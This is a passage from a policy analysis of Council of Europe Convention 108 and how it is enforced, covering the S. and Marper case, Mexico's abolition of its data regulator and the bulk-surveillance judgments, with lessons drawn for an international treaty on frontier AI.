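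Greenleaf's 2018 presentation contrasts an EU adequacy finding with joining Convention 108+. The EU can find a country adequate for only one sector, or based on rules that protect only data arriving from Europe. His examples were the EU's draft decision on Japan and its Privacy Shield arrangement with the United States, which the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. A country that joins Convention 108+ must protect all personal data within its jurisdiction. A government that wants only the trade benefits of adequacy can therefore give foreigners' data more protection than its own citizens' data, but this would not satisfy the treaty.

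### Did Strasbourg or Brussels change the law?

It is hard to credit Convention 108 with the laws of its later parties, for three reasons. First, a state must have a suitable law before it joins, so parties would have such laws even if the treaty had prompted none of them. Second, the states that join may be those that already wanted strong privacy rules for their own reasons. Third, the EU was offering market access for much the same reforms.

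The order of events in Latin America illustrates all three. Argentina passed its law in 2000, obtained an EU adequacy decision in 2003 and joined Convention 108 in 2019. Uruguay passed its law in 2008, obtained its decision in 2012 and joined in 2013. The Council of Europe began actively promoting the convention outside Europe only in 2008, so the prospect of joining can explain few of the earlier laws there.

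Scholars who emphasise EU power call this the "Brussels effect", a term coined by the law professor Anu Bradford. *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard*, by Rustad and Koenig, describes how multinationals find it easier to apply the strictest rules everywhere than to follow different ones in each country. An article on E-International Relations extends the argument to governments and finds that the GDPR influences them because their economies depend on access to the European market. Chile, for example, reformed its law in 2024 without joining Convention 108, and its bill was very similar to the GDPR, according to *The European model*, an analysis by CNIL, France's data protection authority.

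The EU has also influenced the treaty directly. CNIL notes that Convention 108+ adopted some of the GDPR's innovations, and according to Greenleaf, the negotiators postponed their last meeting until the EU had finished the GDPR. Many provisions in recent laws therefore match both texts. In 2018 Greenleaf had checked at least 30 countries outside Europe. He found 20 whose regulators could issue binding decisions and impose sanctions, and 15 that required organisations to report data breaches to the regulator. He listed these provisions both as early effects of the GDPR and as standards of Convention 108+. Convention 108+ had been open for signature for only a month then, so it can have caused few of them.

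The EU built on the convention, which is the best argument for the treaty's influence. The Directive's preamble states that its principles "give substance to and amplify" those of the 1981 convention. On this view, a country that copies the EU also indirectly copies the convention. The argument has some merit, but it supports the convention as a model text, and the EU could still have borrowed its principles if the Council of Europe had published only a recommendation instead of a binding treaty. *The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance* points out that the core principles of the convention and the OECD guidelines largely mirror each other because the two sets of drafters were in contact.

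Some writers hope that the EU's power can help spread the treaty. *The Modernized Convention on Personal Data Protection* reports the argument of Lee Bygrave, a specialist in privacy law, that a "Strasbourg effect" might even override the Brussels effect. Convention 108+ is less prescriptive than the GDPR and so easier for other countries to adopt, and the EU could encourage them to join by rewarding membership in adequacy decisions. So far few countries have responded. The EU would also control the reward and could change its terms without asking the treaty's other parties.

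### When staying out costs trade

The British case and the later ones share a mechanism. A group of countries controls something that businesses elsewhere need, in this case its residents' personal data, and makes access depend on a legal standard. Companies that fear losing access press their own government to meet that standard. In the early 1980s, a country secured access by ratifying Convention 108. Since 1995, the EU has largely controlled access through adequacy decisions.

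The threat of losing access to foreign data pushed Britain to legislate, although it had hardly been carried out. Two Swedish refusals from 1974 and repeated anxious questions in Parliament were enough, because companies had to plan for possible restrictions. But a law passed to protect access tends to go only as far as access requires. The British government rejected Lindop's codes of practice and left out paper records, and ratification required neither. Countries need some other pressure, such as public concern or a determined regulator, to go beyond the minimum.

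The mechanism is also weaker against a country that its trading partners depend on too heavily to exclude. The United States still has no general federal privacy law, yet the EU has approved three successive arrangements for sending personal data there, and its courts struck down the first two. Both sides had too much to lose from a complete halt. This is an awkward precedent for frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are American. Parties to an AI treaty would need to be able and willing to withhold something those developers want, such as customers, chips or data centres, even at a loss to themselves. If American companies could sell to the parties on the same terms whether or not their government joined, the treaty would give the US government no commercial reason to change its law.

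## How Convention 108 is enforced

Convention 108 has no court, inspectors or penalties. States that join it must write its principles into national law and deal with breaches themselves. If a state itself breaks the treaty, the only body the treaty provides is a committee of the parties, which can give advice but cannot force the state to comply. In most of Europe, the European Court of Human Rights fills part of this gap by relying on Convention 108 when it interprets the right to private life. Whether breaches have consequences, the fourth question, therefore depends largely on where they take place.

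### What the 1981 text provides

A person whose employer or police force misuses personal data cannot bring a claim under Convention 108 itself. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) states that the treaty was not designed to be self-executing, so "individual rights cannot be derived from it". The person has to rely on the national law that implements the treaty and any civil, administrative or criminal sanctions it provides.

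Representatives of the parties sit on a consultative committee. Under the 1981 text, it may propose better ways of applying the treaty, suggest amendments and, if a party asks, give an opinion on how the treaty applies. It has no power to hear complaints from individuals, inspect a country or demand documents. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters did not want an international data protection authority and thought it inappropriate for the committee to settle disputes formally. A government could ask the committee whether another party was complying, but the answer would not bind either government.

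The treaty does more for cooperation between national authorities. Each party names an authority to answer requests from the others. A resident of Uruguay who wants to see a file in Portugal, for example, can send the request through the Uruguayan authority. The Portuguese authority can refuse only on certain grounds, including national sovereignty, security and public policy. This procedure helps people use rights they already have under national law, but it doesn't help them if their government has taken those rights away.

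Other parties also have few ways to put pressure on a state that breaks the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, they can suspend a treaty towards a state that seriously violates it, but usually only if they all agree. They cannot easily withhold data either, because Article 12 generally bans parties from blocking transfers to one another and makes no exception for a party in breach. A state that breaks the treaty can therefore keep the commercial benefit of belonging to it. The drafters reasoned that transfers between parties were safe because every party offered a minimum level of protection, but they created no procedure to check that this remained true.

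### Independent regulators

The duty to have a data protection regulator came only with the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2001), which has been in force since July 2004 and binds only the states that ratify it. A regulator must act "in complete independence", have powers to investigate and intervene, and be able to go to court or report violations to the judicial authorities. It must hear claims from anyone concerned about the handling of their data, and people must be able to appeal against its decisions.

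A regulator's independence matters most when it is investigating the government. Tax offices, police forces and health services hold some of the largest files on individuals, and a regulator that takes orders from a minister will find it hard to rule against them.

The protocol's other main article allows transfers of personal data to a country outside the treaty only if that country protects the data adequately. National law can allow exceptions for the interests of the person concerned or for important public interests. It can also allow a transfer if the exporter offers safeguards, such as contract clauses, that the authorities find adequate.

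The 2001 protocol made a specific national institution responsible for enforcement, which improved on a general promise to establish sanctions. But it left international enforcement unchanged, and the committee gained no power to check whether a regulator was independent or still existed.

### The review that Convention 108+ would add

Convention 108+, which is still four short of the 38 ratifications it needs to enter into force, would let the committee evaluate how well each party's legal measures work. Parties would commit to taking an active part in the evaluation. If a party did not comply with the convention, the committee would recommend corrective measures.

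The voting rules in the Council of Europe's protocol would make it hard for a government to block criticism of itself. The party under review would have no vote, and the others would decide by a four-fifths majority. If the EU joined, a decision would also need a majority of the votes from states outside it, so EU members could not criticise an outside state on their own. Neither the EU nor its members could vote on a review of the EU or a member state if it concerned a matter within the EU's competence.

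National regulators would also need the power to issue decisions on violations, and could impose administrative sanctions. They could not take instructions from anyone, and governments would have to give them adequate resources. However, a party could by law exempt its national security and defence work from the committee's evaluation where this was necessary and proportionate.

The committee might struggle to use its new powers, because it could decide nothing unless at least 34 parties to the protocol took part. If the protocol took effect with exactly 38 parties, all but four would have to attend. The Council of Europe's *49th Plenary Meeting Abridged Report* (2025) shows that only 33 of the 55 parties to the original convention sent anyone to that November's meeting. Governments may take more interest once the committee has decisions to make, but a review system that needs nearly full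 attendance looks fragile.

The Council of Europe's *63rd Bureau Meeting Abridged Report* (2025) shows that the committee's steering group was already discussing the preparations in March 2025, with the method for a first round of evaluations on its agenda. Even a successful evaluation would end in a recommendation, and Convention 108+ sets no penalty for ignoring it.

### How the European Court of Human Rights uses the treaty

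The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights and cannot enforce Convention 108 directly. But since the 1990s it has used Convention 108 to interpret Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life but doesn't mention personal data. In *Z v Finland* (1997), a case about the disclosure of a woman's HIV status, the Court cited Convention 108 in explaining why national law must protect medical records.

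This gives individuals an indirect way to enforce some of the treaty's principles. They must first go through the national courts. If they then win at the European Court of Human Rights, the state is legally bound to comply with the judgment, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers supervises how it does so. Neither Convention 108 nor its protocols offer anything comparable.

### From treaty principle to police practice: S. and Marper

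The best-known example is *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008). In 2001, police in Sheffield arrested S., an 11-year-old boy, for attempted robbery, and Michael Marper for harassing his partner, and took fingerprints and DNA samples from both. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. Both asked the police to destroy the records.

Until that year the police would normally have had to do so. Parliament had just changed the law in England and Wales so that they could keep the records of people whom no court had convicted, without any time limit. S. and Marper lost in every British court. In the House of Lords, then the highest, most of the judges doubted that keeping the records interfered with private life at all. The case then went to the European Court's Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges found unanimously in December 2008 that Britain had violated Article 8.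 Convention 108 helped them at several points:

1. The judges had to decide whether the records fell within private life. They noted that fingerprints, DNA profiles and the cell samples themselves were all personal data as Convention 108 defines it, and held that merely storing them interfered with private life.
2. They then needed a standard for judging the interference. They cited the limits in Article 5 of Convention 108 on excessive data and on how long organisations may keep it, along with the treaty's rules on security and on sensitive data.
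3. They compared British law with that standard. The police could keep the records whatever the person's age and however minor the suspected offence, without a time limit or an independent review. The judges called this power "blanket and indiscriminate", and observed that no other country in the Council of Europe appeared to go so far.

The judgment required Britain to change its law but did not specify the replacement, and reform took years. In 2010 a Labour government passed an act that would generally have let police keep the DNA profiles of unconvicted adults for six years. The coalition that took office that May never brought those provisions into force. Its Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 set stricter rules, modelled on Scotland's, which took effect in October 2013. The table shows the main changes for an adult in England and Wales with no earlier convictions.

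| Situation | Before | Since October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of a recordable offence | Police keep profile and fingerprints indefinitely | No change |
| Charged with a serious offence but not convicted | Indefinitely | Three years, or five if a court agrees |
| Arrested for a serious offence but not charged | Indefinitely | Three years, if an independent commissioner agrees |
| Arrested for a minor offence but not convicted | Indefinitely | Police must delete them |
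| The DNA sample itself | Indefinitely | Police must normally destroy it within six months |

The Home Office reported that it had removed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles of innocent people from the national database and destroyed about 7.7 million samples. This is a large change in conduct, and evidence of this kind is missing for most of the world's privacy laws. However, the change took more than 12 years from the arrests and almost five from the judgment. Northern Ireland passed a similar law in 2013 but had still not brought it into force in 2020, when the Court ruled against Britain again in a related case.

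Convention 108's contribution is less clear. The judges also relied on Article 8, a Council of Europe recommendation about police data, and the practice of Scotland and other European countries, so they might well have reached the same result without the treaty. Britain had been a party to Convention 108 since 1987, but the treaty's procedures had not stopped Parliament from removing the time limit. The change came because two individuals could take their government to a court whose judgments bind it.

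People in nine of the treaty's 55 parties, Russia and the eight countries outside Europe, have no such option today. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters of Convention 108 wanted a separate treaty partly because the human rights convention was "closed" to non-members. Opening the data protection treaty to the world therefore extended its principles to countries where the Court could not enforce them. Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but that court interprets a different treaty and has no formal connection with Convention 108.

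### Mexico abolishes its regulator

Mexico joined Convention 108 and the 2001 protocol in 2018. The Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Request for Accession by the United Mexican States* (2017) had reviewed Mexico's laws article by article. It noted that the Mexican constitution established an autonomous and independent body to protect personal data, the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI).

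In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed to abolish the INAI as part of a wider reform. His government argued that it was expensive and bloated, had failed to guarantee access to information and had covered up corruption. Congress passed the reform late that year. Mendoza Iserte and Sánchez García, who both worked at the INAI, write in *Mexico risks losing its independent Data Protection Authority* that the reform also abolished six other agencies.

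Mexico's new data protection and transparency laws followed on 20 March 2025 and took effect the next day. The INAI's responsibility for data held by private companies went to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance. Another body, Transparency for the People, took over access to federal government information, but the *General Law on Transparency and Access to Public Information* (Chamber of Deputies, 2025) places it within the same ministry.

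Mexico's rules for companies hardly changed. IAPP's *New authority established for personal data protection in Mexico*, written while the private-sector law was still a proposal, describes it as essentially the same as the 2010 law it would replace. A bank customer in Mexico therefore has much the same rights as before, and an energetic ministry might enforce them well. But the regulator is now part of the executive. The Senate used to appoint the INAI's commissioners, subject to a presidential veto, and the INAI could challenge laws before the Supreme Court.

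Mexico appears to be in breach of the 2001 protocol, because a ministry seems unable to act "in complete independence" of the government it belongs to. Mexico might argue that its officials are free to decide individual cases on their merits, and the treaty gives nobody the authority to rule on that argument.

The strongest objection from an international body came before the reform passed. In August 2024 the UN Special Rapporteurs on privacy and on freedom of expression (2024), who are independent experts, urged the government to reconsider. They warned that scattering the INAI's powers among bodies dependent on the state would weaken those powers, and asked how Mexico would protect personal data without an autonomous authority. They cited the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, which Mexico had ratified in 1981, as the legal basis for privacy, but did not mention Convention 108,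 the treaty that specifically requires an independent data protection regulator.

The committee of Convention 108 appears to have made no public response. Its steering group was meeting in Paris on the day Mexico published the new laws, but the summary of that meeting does not mention them. The laws are also not mentioned in the items in the Council of Europe's *48th Plenary Meeting Draft Abridged Report* (2025), the report of the November 2025 session or the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026). These summaries are short, and officials may have raised the matter privately. Mexico sent nobody to either plenary meeting in 2025, though 21 other parties were also absent that November.

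At both 2025 meetings the committee did discuss Costa Rica, which has applied to join and whose law it has been examining for years. Before a country joins, the committee examines its law, and any Council of Europe member that belongs to the treaty can block the country from joining. After joining, the country faces no further examination. Mexico went through a careful check of its regulator in 2017, but seven years later it could abolish that regulator without having to explain the decision to the Council of Europe.

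Convention 108+ would not have helped here, because Mexico has not signed it. If it did ratify, the committee could review the change and recommend that Mexico restore an independent regulator.

### Russia stays in the treaty but leaves the Court

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights ended six months later, but expulsion did not end its obligations under Convention 108, which is open to non-members. A party can leave Convention 108 by giving six months' notice, and there are no reports that Russia has done so. The committee's attendance list for November 2025 still placed Russia with the other 54 parties rather than with the observers, but recorded no Russian representative.

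Russia is therefore bound by the treaty's principles, but the Court can hear complaints only about events before 16 September 2022. In July 2023 it decided one such complaint, *Glukhin v Russia*. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, a messaging service, and arrested him in the metro about a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration.

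Glukhin said that police had used facial recognition to identify him from the pictures and to find him through the metro's cameras. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology or tell people about it. The judges inferred that the police had used it, because they had identified him quickly, the government did not deny it and there was no other explanation.

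The Court found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Russian law was vague about police processing of biometric data and did not limit the situations in which they could do it, whose data they could process or how long they could store it. The judges held that using such an intrusive technology against a peaceful protester could not be "necessary in a democratic society". They considered Convention 108 and its committee's 2021 guidelines on facial recognition, among other texts. Non-binding guidance can therefore gain some legal weight when a court uses it to interpret a binding right.

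The Court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages, but the ruling changed nothing in Russia, where a June 2022 law had already ended the enforcement of judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. Someone identified by Moscow's cameras in 2024 could not bring a case to the Court. Russia still owes the other parties to Convention 108 the same duties, but none of them can make it comply.

### Can persuasion and assistance do the job?

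Defenders of treaties like Convention 108 would say that most governments that fall short do so because they lack money or expertise, or because the rules are unclear, so advice and training achieve more than penalties. Some scholars of treaty compliance share this view. Defenders would add that a treaty with penalties would attract fewer members. Mexico and Russia might never have joined one, and their citizens would not have benefited.

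The Convention 108 committee does much of what this defence describes. In 2017 it gave Mexico detailed suggestions, such as reconsidering the exemption of credit-reporting companies from its general data protection law. Its guidelines help regulators deal with new technologies, and it has drawn up model contract clauses for sending data abroad. The Council of Europe also runs projects with data protection authorities in Moldova, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine. Moldova ratified the 2018 protocol in May 2026. The projects may have contributed to this, though Moldova also wants to join the EU.

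Persuasion also has some influence before a country joins, because the committee can point out gaps when a government is already drafting legislation and wants the existing parties' approval. In November 2025, Gabon and the Philippines told the committee that they intended to accede to Convention 108+, and Gabon reported on changes to its law.

But neither breach came from a lack of expertise. Mexico had a functioning regulator with more than a decade's experience, and its government chose to close it. Russia did not need help to understand that tracking a protester with facial recognition interferes with private life. Assistance does little when a government understands the rule and does not want to follow it. To influence such a government, the treaty needs some consequence for non-compliance, even a modest one such as a public finding, and Mexico did not face even that.

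The EU dealt with a comparable case differently. At the end of 2011 Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority, ending the commissioner's term almost three years early. The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by failing to respect the regulator's independence. The judgment came too late to save the commissioner's job, but other governments had to take notice. Hungary, like Mexico, was a party to Convention 108 and the 2001 protocol, but in Hungary's case EU law gave the Commission the power to sue.

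An EU adequacy decision might also have deterred Mexico from abolishing the INAI, but Mexico had none. Argentina and Uruguay have adequacy decisions and would risk losing them if their regulators lost their independence. Convention 108 offers no similar incentive, because it protects data transfers even to a party that has abolished its regulator.

The case for persuasion is even weaker for frontier AI. The United States and China have the technical staff to test advanced models, so if either broke a treaty on training or testing, it would probably do so because it expected to gain. Technical assistance would not remove that incentive. A treaty that required governments to regulate themselves would also face the problem seen in Mexico, because a government that wanted its developers to move faster could close the agency supervising them. The treaty would need a body outside that government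 with the power to report this publicly, and other parties willing to respond.

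## Mass surveillance and the security exception in Convention 108

Convention 108 gives governments two ways to exempt intelligence work from its principles. Article 9 lets a state depart from some of the rules if it meets certain conditions. Article 3 lets it declare that the treaty does not apply to a category of files, such as those of its security service. Britain made no such declaration for its intelligence agencies, so the treaty still covered them in 2013, when leaked documents indicated that they were intercepting internet traffic on a huge scale. Convention 108 had not prevented this and gave nobody a way to challenge it. Campaigners instead succeeded under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a very similar exception but also a court to apply it.

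### The two ways out

Under Article 9 a state may depart from the treaty's rules on the quality of data, on sensitive data and on people's access to their own files. National law must provide for the departure, which must also be "a necessary measure in a democratic society" for one of a few purposes, including state security and the suppression of crime. The state may not depart from the duties to keep data secure and to provide sanctions and remedies. A security service may therefore refuse to tell a suspect that it has a file on him, but Article 9 does not excuse it from keeping the file secure.

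The drafters copied Convention 108's test for exceptions from the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council of Europe explained in 1981 that state security meant protecting national sovereignty against internal or external threats, including the state's international relations. It added that nobody could set criteria for necessity that would apply to all countries at all times. Someone therefore has to judge each case, and Convention 108 leaves that to the state that wants the exception.

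Article 3 does not require a state to show that an exclusion is necessary. The drafters let states exclude only files that national law did not yet protect. Oddly, this meant a country could leave its security service's files out of the treaty only if it had given them no protection.

According to declarations filed with the Council of Europe, eleven of the 55 parties have used Article 3 to exclude security files or state secrets, and ten still do. Andorra, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, North Macedonia, Romania and Türkiye exclude files kept for national security. Ireland's exclusion covers any data that the justice or defence minister considers is or was kept to safeguard the state. Azerbaijan, Moldova and Russia exclude state secrets, so their governments can take a file out of the treaty by classifying it. Montenegro excluded security files in 2006 but withdrew the declaration in 2011.

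The countries with the largest surveillance programmes are not on this list. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights counted at least seven European states that officially ran bulk interception, the mass collection of communications, mostly from people of no interest to the agencies. They were Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. None of them had excluded security files, perhaps because Article 9 had never constrained them.

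### What the 2013 disclosures showed

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents indicated that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was tapping fibre-optic cables and storing huge volumes of data under a programme called TEMPORA. The British government would neither confirm nor deny that TEMPORA existed.

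A parliamentary committee gave a fuller account in March 2015, which the European Court of Human Rights summarises in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). GCHQ had two main systems for processing intercepted traffic. The first monitored a very small percentage of the roughly 100,000 channels that carry the global internet. It compared the traffic with a list of identifiers of known targets, such as email addresses, and discarded everything that did not match. The second monitored fewer channels but ran more complex searches to produce an index, and analysts could open only the items listed in it. These identifiers and search terms are called selectors.

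The NSA acknowledged two programmes, PRISM and Upstream. It used PRISM to obtain material from internet companies and, according to the leaked documents, used Upstream to collect data from the cables of American providers. GCHQ admitted receiving material from PRISM.

Convention 108 bound Britain throughout GCHQ's mass surveillance, but there is no evidence that it prevented any of it. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allowed a minister to issue warrants for intercepting external communications, so the interception had a basis in national law, as Article 9 requires. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 exempted personal data from its principles where national security required it, and a minister's certificate was normally enough to prove the need. Britain had not ratified the 2001 protocol, so it had no treaty duty to give an independent regulator powers over the agencies. The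 treaty's committee could not investigate. The treaty may have influenced some of GCHQ's internal rules, such as automatic deletion, but the 2000 Act explains those rules equally well.

Although the United States was not a party to Convention 108, its surveillance had commercial consequences. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two arrangements for sending personal data there, mainly because American agencies could access the data. In the second ruling, the court found that the main US surveillance law did not limit the programmes it authorised and had no guarantees for foreigners. American companies that relied on European data then had to find another legal basis for transferring it. Convention 108 had no comparable penalty for Britain, which had promised to follow its rules.

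### Two complaints to Strasbourg

Between June and December 2013, ten human rights organisations complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British body that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. Because the government would not say whether it had intercepted their messages, the tribunal ruled on assumed facts. It examined GCHQ's unpublished rules in a hearing closed to the organisations, although an independent lawyer argued for disclosure. The government then released a summary of the rules on intelligence from the United States and later added such rules to a public code of practice.

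Other campaigners, including the privacy group Big Brother Watch, applied directly to the European Court of Human Rights in September 2013. Two more applications followed, the last from the ten organisations.

The Swedish case was older and did not depend on a leak. In 2008 Sweden's parliament gave new powers to the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA), its signals intelligence agency. Centrum för rättvisa, a Stockholm foundation that represents people in cases against the state, calls them controversial powers of mass surveillance in *European Court of Human Rights*. The foundation complained to the Court in July 2008. It could not show that the FRA had read its messages, and argued only that the law created a risk that it would.

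The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, decided both cases on 25 May 2021. It accepted that a state may run bulk interception. The judges reasoned that terrorists, criminals and hostile agencies had learned to avoid detection, so governments had wide discretion over whether to have such a system, but less over how to operate it, because it could easily be abused.

Some privacy advocates were disappointed by the judgments, and Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) agrees with critics who saw them as the "grand normalization of mass surveillance". The criticism is partly fair, because the judges gave seven governments a lawful way to continue this surveillance. But they also found that neither of the two systems they reviewed met their conditions.

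### The safeguards the Court required

The British government argued that the only meaningful intrusion came when GCHQ selected a message for examination. The judges held instead that privacy rights apply from the moment of interception, and that the intrusion grows as the agency gets closer to reading about a particular person. They therefore required "end-to-end safeguards".

| Stage | What the agency does | Main safeguards required |
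|---|---|---|
| Interception | Collects traffic from chosen routes and stores it briefly | A body independent of the government approves the operation beforehand, knowing its purpose and the likely routes |
| Automated search | Applies selectors | The approval covers at least the categories of selectors; somebody else in the agency checks each selector that identifies a person before an analyst uses it |
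| Examination | Analysts read what the search found | National law sets the procedure, and the agency keeps detailed records |
| Storage, use and sharing | Writes reports and may pass material abroad | National law limits storage and says when to delete; foreign recipients must have safeguards, and an independent body oversees transfers |

An independent authority must supervise every stage. Anyone who suspects interception must be able to complain to an independent body whose decisions bind the agency. The same safeguards apply to communications data, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. The Court noted that such data, collected in bulk, can give an intimate picture of a person's life even if the messages are encrypted.

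### What was missing

Britain and Sweden failed on almost opposite points.

| Safeguard | Britain, under the 2000 Act | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approval beforehand | No, a minister approved | Yes, a special court |
| Approval covers categories of selectors | No | Yes |
| Rules to protect privacy when sharing abroad | Yes | No |
| Effective review after the event | Yes | No |

The third basic defect the judges found in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* was that analysts could add a selector linked to a named person without anyone else's prior approval. They also criticised the certificates that set out what analysts could read. One category was simply material "providing intelligence on terrorism". Voorhoof (2021) stresses that the Court also found that Britain had violated journalists' right to protect their sources.

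Britain's after-the-fact supervision was better. In 2016 the inspectors examined 970 warrants, equal to 61 per cent of those in force at the end of the year. The judges praised the inspectors and the tribunal but decided unanimously that their work could not make up for the missing controls at the start. By 12 votes to 5, the judges upheld the rules under which Britain requested intercepted material from foreign agencies.

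In Sweden the FRA needed a permit from the Foreign Intelligence Court, and an inspectorate oversaw its work from start to finish. The European Court of Human Rights' press release on the case, *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021), says the Swedish agencies took great care over their duties. The judges still found a violation, by 15 votes to 2. Besides the two gaps in the table, Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data.

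### What changed in British law

Britain had already replaced the law by the time of the judgment. Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016, more than four years earlier, and a new code of practice on interception took effect in March 2018. Under the Act a minister still issues each bulk warrant, but a Judicial Commissioner must approve it first, which is known as the double lock. Warrants last six months, and a commissioner must approve each renewal. The Act also created a right of appeal from the tribunal and an Investigatory Powers Commissioner to oversee the system.

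The Grand Chamber's ruling cannot have caused these reforms. The disclosures, several official reviews and the tribunal case had put pressure on the government, and most of the reviews criticised the old law as unclear. The pending applications in Strasbourg probably added to this. By then the Court had been ruling on secret surveillance for almost four decades, so ministers could expect it to look closely at the new Act.

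The double lock addresses the first of the three British defects. It is less clear whether the 2016 Act fixes the other two, because the Grand Chamber's findings relate only to the 2000 Act, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021). In response to the judgment, the government proposed in 2023 to amend the 2016 Act so that analysts would need independent approval to search for confidential journalistic material or to keep it.

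### The rule in Convention 108+

The 2018 protocol would end the exclusions that Article 3 allows, so the treaty would cover security agencies' data in every state that ratified the protocol. This matters most where EU law does not apply. *The Modernized Convention 108* describes the European Court's data protection judgments as particularly influential in such areas, notably national security.

The new Article 11 also sets stricter conditions for exceptions. An exception must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be proportionate as well as necessary. States could still depart from the rules on data quality, transparency and individual rights, and from the duty to report breaches. They could no longer depart from the safeguards for sensitive data, which the 1981 text lets them do, or from the requirement that all processing be lawful and proportionate.

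Article 11 allows further exceptions for national security and defence where they are necessary and proportionate. A state could limit its data protection authority's powers to investigate its intelligence agencies, issue decisions against them or block their data transfers abroad. National law must still subject the agencies to "independent and effective review and supervision". A body like Britain's commissioner could provide this.

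Article 11 is a clear improvement on the 1981 text but requires less than the Grand Chamber did. The protocol does not require the review to come before an operation starts. A government could also use Article 11 to exclude the treaty's committee, the only international body that might notice that the government's reviewers were not independent.

Some of the current exclusions would also survive, because the protocol will bind only the states that have ratified it. Moldova has ratified it and would lose its exclusion for state secrets, but Ireland, Latvia, Russia and Türkiye have not.

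### Does oversight give away secrets?

Governments have serious reasons for wanting latitude in surveillance. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who saw much of the secret evidence, concluded that no alternative could fully replace bulk interception. The British and Dutch governments told the Court that having to justify selectors in a warrant application would seriously reduce the effectiveness of bulk interception. Agencies use large numbers of selectors and change them often. Telling targets that an agency had intercepted their messages could also defeat the purpose of the interception.

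The Court accepted much of this. It required warrants to list the categories of selectors, but not every selector. It allowed a body other than a court to approve operations if that body was independent of the government, and it did not require agencies to notify their targets. Its conditions mostly concern who reviews an operation and what the agency must show the reviewer, so an agency can comply without telling the public about any operation. Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court works in almost complete secrecy, and Britain's tribunal can examine classified rules in closed session.

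In the two cases, each country's practice also showed how the other's objection could be met. Britain said it was impractical for warrants to name particular channels, but Swedish permits already covered both the channels and the categories of selectors. Sweden argued that a shared interest in secrecy limited the risk of sharing intelligence with foreign agencies. The European Court of Human Rights replied that Britain already required its agencies to take reasonable steps to check that recipients would protect the material.

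Britain's published code normally allowed GCHQ to keep material for up to two years, but the government revealed in court that it deleted most selected messages within a few months. The judges said that the law should state the shorter periods.

Secret oversight requires the public to trust people whose work it cannot see, which is why the ten organisations objected to the closed hearing. Independent approval also takes time, and agencies may lose some intelligence while they wait. These drawbacks matter for how the checks are designed, but they do not justify leaving intelligence work outside a treaty altogether, as the AI Convention allows.

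### How long it took

The British case took seven years and eight months from the first application to the final judgment, and the Swedish case took almost 13 years. Both governments continued to intercept communications in the meantime. Nobody had built a modern large language model when Big Brother Watch and its co-applicants applied in 2013, and GPT-3 was almost a year old by the time they won. If a case about a secret AI programme took as long, the ruling would probably concern systems that the agency had stopped using years before.

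The campaigners could bring these cases only because the European Convention on Human Rights sets conditions on its national security exception. If it had excluded security altogether, the judges would have had nothing to rule on. Convention 108 has nearly the same conditions but no court, and it led to no comparable ruling in 40 years. Conditions on security work therefore do little unless someone outside the government can apply them.

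Outsiders also need to know about surveillance before they can challenge it. In Britain, they learned the scale of the interception from leaked documents, which indicated that GCHQ had gained access to PRISM three years earlier. Sweden's powers were set out in an act of parliament, and outsiders complained within months. To make such disclosure more common, an AI treaty with a security exception could require governments to set out in public law what their agencies may do with frontier models and who must approve it.

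## The AI Convention: what it requires and who has joined

Like Convention 108, the AI Convention sets general duties and lets each government decide how to carry them out. It does not bind any state yet, so the evidence about it comes from its text, its negotiation and what the signatories have done since September 2024. It has given no frontier developer a new legal duty. Its clearest effect so far is in Switzerland, where the government is drafting a law so that it can ratify the Convention.

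### What the parties must do

The treaty covers activities in the "lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe intended the lifecycle to include every stage from design, development and testing to retirement. However, parties may leave out national security work, and the treaty does not apply to defence or to most research on unreleased systems. Its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD and is broad enough to include both a program that ranks job applicants and a frontier model. The full text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), does not mention general-purpose models, computing thresholds or tests for dangerous abilities.

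The treaty sets out seven principles. Most of its duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can count laws it already has. The measures should reflect how severe and how likely the harm is, which each government judges for itself.

| Principle | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| Human dignity and autonomy | Adopt or maintain measures to respect them |
| Transparency and oversight | Ensure adequate requirements, including for identifying AI-generated content |
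| Accountability | Ensure that somebody is responsible for harm to rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Equality | Ensure respect for equality and for existing bans on discrimination |
| Privacy | Ensure that people's privacy and personal data have protection |
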